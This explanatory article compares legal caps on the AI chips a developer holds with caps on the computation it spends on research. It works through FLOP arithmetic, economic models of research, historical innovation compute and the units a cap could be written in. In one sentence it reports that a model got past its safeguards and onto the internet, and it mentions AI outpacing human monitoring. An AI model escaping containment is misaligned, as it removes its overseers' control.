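# Capping the AI compute a developer holds or the compute it uses

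## What an installed-compute cap and a usage cap each restrict

A compute cap is a limit, set by law or by agreement, on the computing resources of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" can mean either the processing capacity of AI chips or the computation a developer does with them. A government might limit the chips a developer holds, or it might not limit chips but instead limit how much computation the developer uses for a particular activity, above all research into better AI. Both ideas are mostly proposals. Their advocates want to slow AI development while AI systems take over much of the work of building their successors.

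### How developers use their chips

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their models on specialised chips in large data centres. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues) reports that training one advanced system takes tens of thousands of these chips. The same chips can do quite different jobs.

Some of a developer's chips run experiments, in which researchers test whether a new algorithm or mix of data helps, usually at small scale. Others carry out the big training runs that produce a finished model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), describes two stages of training: pretraining, which gives a model its grasp of text, and reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant. Other chips run finished models, which is called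 inference. Some inference happens inside the company, where AI systems write code, generate training data and help with experiments. The rest serves paying customers and is called external inference. A developer's research compute is the compute used for experiments, training runs and the AI systems that do research.

The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* puts the final training run at about 10% of all research and development compute, though it warns that the figure rests mainly on an estimate for one laboratory in one year. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) illustrate how a company might report its split between research and customers. Their hypothetical company uses 64% of its compute for research that improves capabilities and 19% for serving customers, leaves 7% idle, and uses the rest for misuse monitoring, other research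 and customer traffic that later feeds into training.

AI research has long depended on both chips and people. Experiments need chips, but spare chips were of little use to a developer without people to think of good experiments, and human researchers take years to train. AI systems that can do research ease the shortage of researchers, because a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow. Compute then determines both how many experiments the developer can run and how many AI researchers it has to design them. If those AI researchers find better methods, the next model is a better researcher, and the cycle repeats. This cycle is usually called recursive self-improvement.

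The strength of the cycle is uncertain, but some of the people closest to it are worried. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in November 2026 that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027 and outpace researchers' ability to monitor it, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up.

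Compute is an obvious thing to limit. Heim and colleagues point out that large stocks of chips are hard to hide, that governments can withhold chips because they are physical objects, and that chips and their use can be measured. Ideas and algorithms are much harder to withhold. A few firms also control the main steps in making the chips.

### The identity that links the two caps

An installed-compute cap limits the chips, clusters, computing speed or power that a developer owns or controls. A usage cap limits the computation a developer spends on a named activity, such as one training run or a year of research.

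One identity connects the two:

computation used = installed peak speed × utilisation × time × share given to the activity

Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, and hardware speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Installed peak speed is the combined speed a developer's chips would have if they all ran at full capacity. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a workload achieves, which is always below one because chips spend some time waiting for data and for one another. Share is the fraction of the resulting computation that goes to the activity in question. Utilisation and share have no units, so multiplying them by peak speed and time gives a number of FLOP.

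A hypothetical developer holds 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips of any make with the combined speed of a million Nvidia H100s. This example assumes a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100, 40% utilisation in every activity, and an even split of computation between research and external inference. The fleet's peak speed is then 9.89 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it delivers about 3.96 × 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 1.25 × 10^28 FLOP over a year of 31.5 million seconds. Research receives half of that, about 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

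Heim and colleagues mention 10^26 operations as an example of a regulatory threshold for a single training run. The invented developer's research would use as much compute in one year as about 62 runs of that size.

| Factor | Example developer | Under an installed-compute cap | Under a usage cap on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed peak speed | 9.89 × 10^20 FLOP/s | Has a ceiling | Free |
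| Utilisation | 40% | Free | Free, if the product stays under the ceiling |
| Time | One year | Free | Free within the accounting period |
| Share given to research | 50% | Free | Free, if the product stays under the ceiling |
| Research computation (the product) | 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year | No ceiling of its own | Has a ceiling |

### What an installed-compute cap leaves free

If a government froze this developer's fleet at its present size, the developer could not add chips, but it could still reassign the ones it has. Raising the research share from 50% to 80% would increase research computation from 6.2 × 10^27 to about 1.0 × 10^28 FLOP a year. If the research share stayed at half, better engineering that raised utilisation from 40% to 50% would increase research computation to 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP a year.

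A much harsher cap has the same gap. If the cap cut the fleet to 500,000 H100-equivalents, the total would fall to about 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP a year, which equals what research used before, so a developer willing to stop serving customers would lose no research compute. At constant utilisation, a cap forces research compute down only when the fraction of the fleet that remains is smaller than research's original share. The example developer reaches that threshold at a cut of one half. A company that uses 64% of its compute for research, as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, would reach it at a cut of a little over a third.

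Few companies would want to shut off their customers. Customers pay for the chips, and *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* notes that revenue brings in investment, which in turn pays for research. Without customers, a developer would have to rely on its reserves and on investors willing to wait for returns. But this market pressure would be weaker for a developer that expected automated research to put it far ahead of everyone else.

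The same essay objects to moratoria on data centres because they would restrict deployment as much as training and research, along with useful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. The identity strengthens this objection somewhat. Under an installed-compute cap, the developer decides how to divide the loss between research and customers, and it may choose to protect the activity that the cap was meant to slow.

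### What a usage cap leaves free

Now suppose the government doesn't limit how many chips the developer holds, but caps its research at 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year, half of what it used before. The developer can no longer make up the lost research compute by moving chips from customers to research or raising utilisation, because the cap applies to the total FLOP used for research. It could still legally double its fleet to 2,000,000 H100-equivalents, which would deliver about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP a year. But research could use at most 12.5% of that, and the rest would have to serve customers, go to some other permitted use or stand idle.

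This arrangement might benefit customers. It also leaves the developer with a large fleet of chips that it could switch to research as soon as the cap ended, which is one source of a "compute overhang".

A yearly ceiling also lets the developer choose when to use its compute. With its original million H100-equivalents, it could use up its allowance of 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP in three months by putting the whole fleet on research. With twice the fleet, it would need about six and a half weeks. A regulator that wanted to limit bursts of research would have to set the cap over a shorter period, or limit the rate as well as the total.

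A share limit, which is a usage cap stated as a percentage, allows more research compute as the fleet grows. A limit of 25% allows the example developer 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP for research today. If the developer doubles its fleet, the same 25% allows 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, the amount it used before the limit. A share limit therefore reduces research compute only until the fleet grows enough to offset it.

The effect of a usage cap also depends on which activity it covers. If final training takes about 10% of research compute, the example developer uses about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP on it, and a cap on training runs alone would leave the other 90% free for experiments and AI workers. A cap on all research covers far more but requires a definition of "research". Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, note that the simplest definition would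 count all of a company's work. They propose a narrower one, partly so that companies can use the remaining compute for safety. Under the simplest definition, the share in the identity becomes 100%, and the usage cap limits everything the fleet computes. It would then be close to an installed-compute cap, except that the developer could own idle chips and would gain nothing from running its chips more efficiently.

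Outsiders can also count chips more easily than they can learn what the chips compute. The first two advantages that Heim and colleagues claim for compute are that large stocks are hard to hide and that a government can withhold them. Both depend on the chips being physical objects, so they favour an installed-compute cap. A usage cap requires someone to know what the chips were doing, which is why Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to begin by reporting how they divide their compute, with outside auditors verifying the reports.

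A developer gets more capability from each FLOP as methods improve, and neither cap limits this. Halving research compute also does not necessarily halve the speed of research.

### The proposals of 2026

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposed a yearly cap on each company's research compute before the current debate began. The subject reached a wider public in July 2026 through an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI. The group responded to the letter within about a week with its own proposals, including minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research. A minimum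 share for customers limits the share left for everything else, so a 100% minimum would stop frontier training entirely. In November, Larsen and Dean proposed a 15% limit on capabilities research, starting in January 2027.

The heads of the largest laboratories also want to slow down, but they have mostly favoured policies other than compute caps. Pachocki proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. Kaplan welcomed work on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, but warned of drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would miss whatever a model gains at that stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation that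 would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Diario TI's Spanish-language account of the essay, he would prefer to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, rather than cap computing power. A capability threshold is more directly tied to the danger, but someone has to measure the capability first, whereas a developer can count its chips and plan its FLOP before it trains anything.

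A limited search of news from October to 4 December 2026 found no government or company that had adopted an installed-compute cap or a usage cap. The search did not cover bills before legislatures or local moratoria on data centres, so it could have missed such measures. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* presents pacing as an idea with many proposals and no settled form.

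Companies have delayed or suspended particular work. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and introduced an experimental 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve later ones, as Business Standard reported in *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September after one of them got past its safeguards and onto the internet. These steps change when a developer does certain work, or which model does it, but they don't limit the chips it holds or the research computation it uses over a year. During Anthropic's 14 days, for example, the same chips can presumably run an older model.

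Government action has also stopped short of a cap. The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House in September does not legally compel the companies to change their behaviour, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and Congress was negotiating tighter ones in late November, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. Those rules reduce what Chinese developers can buy from abroad but set no maximum for any American company.

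A binding American cap would need either the president's signature or a veto override, which takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an override would be hard to achieve even after the Democrats' large gains in the midterm elections. Companies could try to agree on a cap among themselves, but *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that US antitrust law might treat this as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

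## How far less compute slows AI research

A developer that loses research compute can try to make up the loss by choosing its experiments more carefully, running them at a smaller scale or stopping unpromising ones early. The more it can make up, the lower a cap has to be to slow its research by a given amount. Published estimates of how much it can make up differ widely.

### Labour and experiments

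Economists model research as production with two inputs. Cognitive labour is the thinking that goes into ideas, code and the reading of results, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computation that tests the ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two in a formula that economists often use for workers and machines:

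F = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is research effort, E is experiment compute, L is cognitive labour, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of compute. The key parameter is σ, the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a developer minimising its costs will use σ% more compute per unit of labour. The formula assumes that σ is the same for every mix of inputs. When σ = 1, it becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ).

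When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits progress. Either is plausible for AI research. More thought can replace some experiments, because good researchers design and select them better, but machine learning is an empirical field, so researchers still have to run some experiments.

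A second equation turns effort into progress:

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F^λ

A is the quality of today's algorithms and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether good ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel.

The table below shows research effort for equal weights (γ = 0.5), with each input set to 1 at today's level. It compares a tenfold cut in experiment compute with today's labour to the same cut after AI systems have multiplied labour a hundredfold.

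| Experiment compute | Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 (complements) | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 26.6 |

At today's level of labour, the compute cut reduces research effort in every case, and the estimates differ by little more than a factor of two. With abundant labour, the cut still removes nine tenths of research effort if labour and compute are complements, but only about 12% if they are substitutes. In the complements case, no amount of extra labour can raise effort above twice the experiment compute.

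These figures assume that neither input is already in short supply. A commenter on an essay by Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, pointed out that the results depend heavily on this assumption. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and the number of researchers by only three or four, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the two were in balance now. If a developer had ten times as much compute relative to labour as in the table, with σ = 0.5, a tenfold cut in compute would reduce its research effort by 45% rather than 82%, because much of the compute was adding little.

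### Why the estimates disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed with the price of labour relative to that of compute.

Their first version uses raw compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If labour and compute were complements, that share would have fallen. The estimate is σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so the two look like strong substitutes.

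The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. Those runs grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive relative to wages, even though computation was getting cheaper. As they became more expensive, companies spent a growing share on them, which suggests that experiments and researchers are complements. The estimate is σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

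So the same spending records support opposite conclusions, depending on whether small experiments are good enough to guide work on large models. Some evidence suggests they are. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, observes that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have been getting scarcer for ten years. If this scarcity were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he argues that it has not.

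Under the second version, a developer could run as many near-frontier experiments as before if a cap halved both its experiment compute and the size of the largest training runs. Its algorithms would improve at the same rate, though it would have less compute for training models that use them. A cap on experiments that let training runs keep growing would slow algorithmic research much more.

The data are weak in any case. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in that year, in line with the 10% share for final training runs mentioned earlier. A constant error in the ratio would cancel out of the calculation,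 but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute or, more cheaply, ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. It would be more useful for a regulator to know how much less they would achieve with half the compute, and a survey could include that question too.

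Without good data on AI research, people have borrowed estimates from manufacturing, where one estimate of σ for US factories is 0.7. Davidson calculates that if this held for AI research, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster than today with compute fixed. Other economic estimates give ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

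He doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They describe factories that hired more workers, whereas automated researchers may also become cleverer and think faster. They can run experiments at a thousandth of full size, too, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. The estimates also come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. His best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0, which would make labour and compute mild complements and put the ceiling at 32 times today's pace or higher. In the formula this ceiling is proportional to experiment compute, so a tenfold cut would lower it from 32 times to about three.

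Much of Davidson's case rests on his judgement of what ceiling is plausible, informed by conversations with AI researchers, but it still seems a better guide than factory data. On his numbers, a compute cap would matter fairly little early in the automation of research and a great deal later, when AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude and progress is limited by experiments.

### AI researchers run on chips

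The table's last row has a flaw. It cuts experiment compute to a tenth and leaves the labour alone, which makes sense for people but not for AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, labour is the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies the developer can run:

L = H + (A × inference compute) / c

H is human labour and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Better algorithms (a higher A) let the same chips run more AI researchers.

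Suppose AI systems do nearly all the work and a cap removes nine tenths of the chips used for experiments and nine tenths of those used to run AI researchers. Labour falls from 100 to 10 and experiment compute from 1 to 0.1. Research effort then falls to exactly a tenth of its previous level, whatever the value of σ. If the inputs are substitutes, effort falls from 30.3 to 3.0, compared with 26.6 in the table, where labour stayed at 100. The developer can't avoid this loss by moving chips between experiments and AI researchers, because in this model the best split doesn't depend on the total number of chips.

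A cap would slow research more as AI systems replace human researchers, provided it covers the chips those systems run on. Under a cap only on compute for experiments, developers could keep adding AI researchers, which would undo most of the cap's effect if labour turns out to be a substitute for compute.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far this shift has gone. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues cite this report but found no data on the share of any laboratory's research spending that goes to AI labour. They assume the share is still low.

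Some kinds of AI labour make better use of scarce experiments than others. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) separates coding from "research taste", the ability to choose research directions and learn from results. In the model's later stages, further gains in coding help less and less because the developer runs short of experiment compute, but better taste still helps because it gets more out of each experiment. The model leaves out a possible shift towards kinds of research that need fewer experiments, which co-author Lifland thinks might speed up progress. The group acknowledges that many of the model's parameters are intuitive guesses.

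### What past innovations needed

One can also look at how much compute researchers used to develop the methods AI companies now rely on, instead of fitting a formula. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) does this for 36 pretraining innovations. They come from Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the earlier models on which these two were based. Both companies published unusually detailed accounts of their methods.

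For each innovation, Barnett used the original paper to estimate the total FLOP used and the combined peak speed of the hardware, in trillions of FLOP per second (TFLOP/s). He found the total FLOP mainly by summing the compute he calculated for every model trained in the paper. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Barnett got a few figures from correspondence with the researchers and could not recover some others.

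Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of FLOP. Most of these are more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics, so nobody had to train a whole model to check whether they harmed the results. Among the rest, the FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Chip speed per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money.

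Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a cap. Two very tight limits, one equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model, and the other eight H100s, would each have ruled out only about half. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Each cap would have ruled out a different half of his innovations. The next table sorts them by a limit of 10^21 FLOP, which he gives as an example of a monthly allowance, and by a hardware limit of 8,000 TFLOP/s, roughly eight H100s. The table counts the one innovation that used exactly 8,000 TFLOP/s as allowed.

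| | Hardware within limit | Hardware above limit | Hardware unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP within limit or negligible | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| FLOP above limit | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The FLOP limit would have allowed six innovations that the hardware limit would have blocked. Five of them used negligible FLOP. One of the six is ZeRO, a way of spreading the data structures used to train a model across many chips. Its developers used about 50,000 TFLOP/s of hardware, equivalent to about 50 H100s. They needed a big cluster to show that the method worked at scale, but only for a short time, so their total FLOP stayed well under the FLOP limit.

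Most of the advances that only a hardware cap would block are techniques for running large clusters. A developer limited to a small number of chips would have little use for them. Losing them would matter more to other companies hoping to copy them, or to the developer once the cap ended.

The FLOP limit would have stopped 18 innovations, including most of the recent changes to model design and training. Hardware figures are missing for twelve of these. Barnett found that projects that used more FLOP tended to use more hardware, so some of the twelve probably exceeded eight H100s, and the hardware cap might have stopped more innovations than were counted.

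However, a developer can get around a hardware cap by waiting. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, eight H100s deliver about 10^23 FLOP in a year. Of the 27 innovations that used a measurable amount of FLOP, 20 needed less than that, so researchers might have completed each of them on eight chips within a year if memory had not been an obstacle. Under a FLOP cap, waiting doesn't help until the next allowance arrives. Together, the two limits would have blocked at least 24 of the 36 innovations as their developers carried them out, which is a good argument for using both if the aim is to slow algorithmic research.

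But either limit would have to be far below anything that governments or campaigners have discussed for large developers. The reported experiments behind all 36 innovations used about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in total. The example developer in the previous section, with its million H100-equivalents, could do that much computation in about an hour.

The compute needed to develop an innovation is rising. Barnett projected that if the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s, and the median among innovations with measurable FLOP would be 10^24 FLOP. He thought caps at those levels might slow progress, and noted that they were still 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Even in 2028, a cap that halved the example developer's fleet would leave enough compute to run 500 median-sized projects at once.

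He counted only the experiments in published papers about ideas that worked. Failed attempts, early exploration and later tests of whether an idea still held at scale could have used much more compute, and a cap would restrict all of that work too. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used. But researchers may have needed less than his figures show, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to be frugal. Under a cap, they would run smaller experiments, stop them sooner and perhaps look for different kinds of innovation.

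He also left out reinforcement learning and other work done after pretraining, as well as all unpublished work at closed laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 he said that the later stages generally used much less compute than pretraining, but he warned that this might not last.

The study supports fairly well the narrow conclusion that good ideas can come from small experiments, so a cap will not stop them. It can't show how fast they would come. A count of innovations gives a minor refinement the same weight as the transformer, and it does not measure delay, though a developer with a tenth of the compute might find the same things several years later.

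### Working with an exponent of 0.7

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Davidson reports AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion (the rapid improvement of AI by AI) about five times faster. If speed is proportional to compute raised to some power, that power is log 5 / log 10, or about 0.7.

If the same relation holds when compute is reduced, a tenfold cut would make research five times slower. Halving compute would reduce the speed of research to about 62% of what it was. To halve the speed, a government would have to take away about 63% of the compute.

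Larsen and Dean's proposal to limit capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute gives a more realistic case. Their illustrative company used 64% of its compute for such research, so the limit would cut its research compute by a factor of 4.3. With an exponent of 0.7, a year's progress would then take about two years and nine months, as long as the fleet did not grow.

One reason to be careful with this number is that it estimates the effect of adding compute, and the effect of cutting it may differ. A constant exponent is a special case of the formula given earlier, and in general the exponent changes as compute shrinks. With labour fixed, the exponent rises towards 1 if the two inputs are complements, so each further cut slows research more than the last, and falls towards zero if they are substitutes.

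The other is that the estimate describes a period when AI systems do the research. A cap then shrinks both labour and experiments, and the formula gives an exponent of λ, the allowance for wasted parallel effort. A value of 0.7 for λ seems reasonable, but nobody has measured it for AI researchers. The exponent is probably lower today, because people still do much of the work and keep their jobs after a cut in compute.

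Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) reach a starker result using a different method. They study the time horizon, the research organisation METR's measure of how long a task AI systems can complete. Both the time horizon and compute grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the time horizon's growth rate must be proportional to that of compute, because spending on compute also drives the discovery of better algorithms. A cap that halved the growth rate of compute would then eventually halve the growth rate of the time horizon, and a cap that froze compute would eventually stop that growth. However, the model assumes that improvement in software cannot become self-sustaining, which is the possibility that worries advocates of a cap.

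### Could research speed up under a fixed cap?

If a cap froze compute, AI systems might still be able to keep accelerating their own improvement on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this also depends on σ. If labour and compute are complements, fixed compute bounds research effort, and runaway growth requires φ to be above 1. Ideas would then have to get easier to find so quickly that even a constant team of humans could set off runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If labour and compute are substitutes, runaway growth requires only that φ + λ exceed 1, which they consider possible.

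Davidson objects that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. A developer that doubles the efficiency of its algorithms can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows.

Cunningham and colleagues have the most recent evidence on how strong the feedback is. They estimate that progress would accelerate without any growth in compute or staff if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a combined score from many benchmarks) raised research productivity by more than about 15%. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so a given percentage increase in effort yields the same percentage increase in efficiency. From past models, they estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index, which puts the threshold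 at 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when coding agents had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

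That 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But it is an average over a period when AI became much more useful, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising and do not rule out reaching the threshold soon.

Davidson and Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the strength of the feedback at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Anything above 1 means acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9%, against a threshold of 15%, would be about 0.6 on a similar scale. The two estimates don't really conflict, because the first is for the period after AI systems have taken over AI research and the second is for the past two years.

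A government might therefore find a freeze sufficient now but inadequate later. Progress on a fixed stock of chips gradually slows if feedback is below the threshold, but accelerates if feedback is above it. In the second case, cutting the stock only makes the acceleration start from a slower pace.

Better algorithms may also require more compute to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, a developer with a fixed amount of training compute would eventually gain nothing from new algorithms, and a cap would be very effective. But researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Under a cap, they would have a strong reason to look for methods that help smaller runs.

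### One company and the whole field

The discussion so far covers a single developer working from its own ideas, but developers also borrow ideas from others. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed 5 and took the other 12 from elsewhere.

Suppose a cap on DeepSeek alone had made its research five times slower, while everyone else kept publishing. If the 17 innovations were equally valuable, the flow of new methods into its models would have fallen by only 24%, because it could have kept using other people's methods. If the same cap had covered everyone, the flow would have fallen by 80%.

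The 24% is a rough estimate, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. That would make DeepSeek's true share of the ideas smaller, and capping its compute would have even less effect. A closed laboratory that relies heavily on unpublished methods may have more to lose when its own research slows.

A cap that binds only the largest developers slows them more than it slows the field as a whole. If one leader has four followers, each with a fifth of its compute, then with an exponent of 0.7 each follower does research at about a third of the leader's speed. If a government caps the leader at the followers' level, the leader's research slows by 68%, but the combined research of the five companies falls by only 29%, assuming their contributions simply add up. The followers continue as before and can still use whatever the leader published earlier, so they catch up.

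A cap may still be worthwhile for someone who wants more time to prepare for dangerous systems, because it slows the most advanced developer. But it also shortens the time between the first company to reach a dangerous capability and the next, and it gives the leader a strong reason to resist the cap or move its research to where the cap doesn't apply.

Barnett argued that US export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, because these states already have enough hardware to develop the kind of innovations he studied. But he also found that the compute needed to develop such innovations is growing, which suggests that this will become less true over time. Rival states that have the algorithms also still need chips to train and run large models.

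Secrecy would keep some of the leader's ideas from its followers, but others would leak. Davidson, writing for Forethought, expects software progress to reach covert projects much more readily than hardware progress. He also worries about Plan A, AI Futures Project's proposed deal between the United States and China, which would require companies to make their new algorithms public. This would help China catch up in algorithms, and he fears that China would then be much better placed to win a race if the deal broke down.

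## The units in which a cap can be written

A law that caps compute has to state the limit in some unit, and the choice of unit can matter as much as the number. A 100-megawatt data centre full of Nvidia's current Rubin chips holds about a third fewer chips than the same site full of H100s, but it is more than five times larger when measured in the unit that US export controls use.

A government could write a cap on installed compute in chips, FLOP/s, H100-equivalents, total processing performance or megawatts, and a cap on usage in accelerator-hours or FLOP. It could also write either kind of cap in money.

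### Why one chip has several speeds

The simplest unit is the number of chips. But fast and slow chips would count the same, so a developer under such a cap would want to replace every chip with the fastest one on the market.

The law would also have to define what counts as one chip. Nvidia's datasheet lists two versions of the H100, one about three quarters as fast as the other. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes newer products that join two pieces of silicon in one package. There is also no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

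A cap in FLOP/s would avoid most of these problems, but one chip has several speeds, partly because it can work with numbers of different lengths. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's specifications page, *H100*, the chip's general-purpose circuits reach 67 trillion FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. Its tensor cores, which multiply blocks of numbers at once, reach 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

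These figures leave out sparsity, a shortcut for data with many zeros. If at least two of every four numbers in a group are zero, the chip can skip them and work up to twice as fast. Nvidia's datasheet lists speeds with sparsity, so its 16-bit figure is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, the same as the 8-bit speed without it. A cap written without specifying which speed to use could be wrong by a factor of two.

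A chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that faster memory lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently. Memory speed is especially important when a model writes text, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new piece of text. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that computing speed has grown much faster than memory speed. As a result, memory often limits a chip's performance.

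| | H100 | H200 | H20 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 | 4,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 141 | 96 | 288 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 22 |
| Speed of links to nearby chips (terabytes per second) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |

Under a cap in FLOP/s, an H100 and an H200 count the same, although Nvidia (2023) lists the H200's memory as 43% faster. The gap is bigger for the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A developer limited to the combined speed of 1,000 H100s could hold about 6,700 H20s. The H20s' memory would deliver about eight times as much data per second as the H100s', so they could probably run many more copies of an AI researcher, though they would draw nearly four times as much power.

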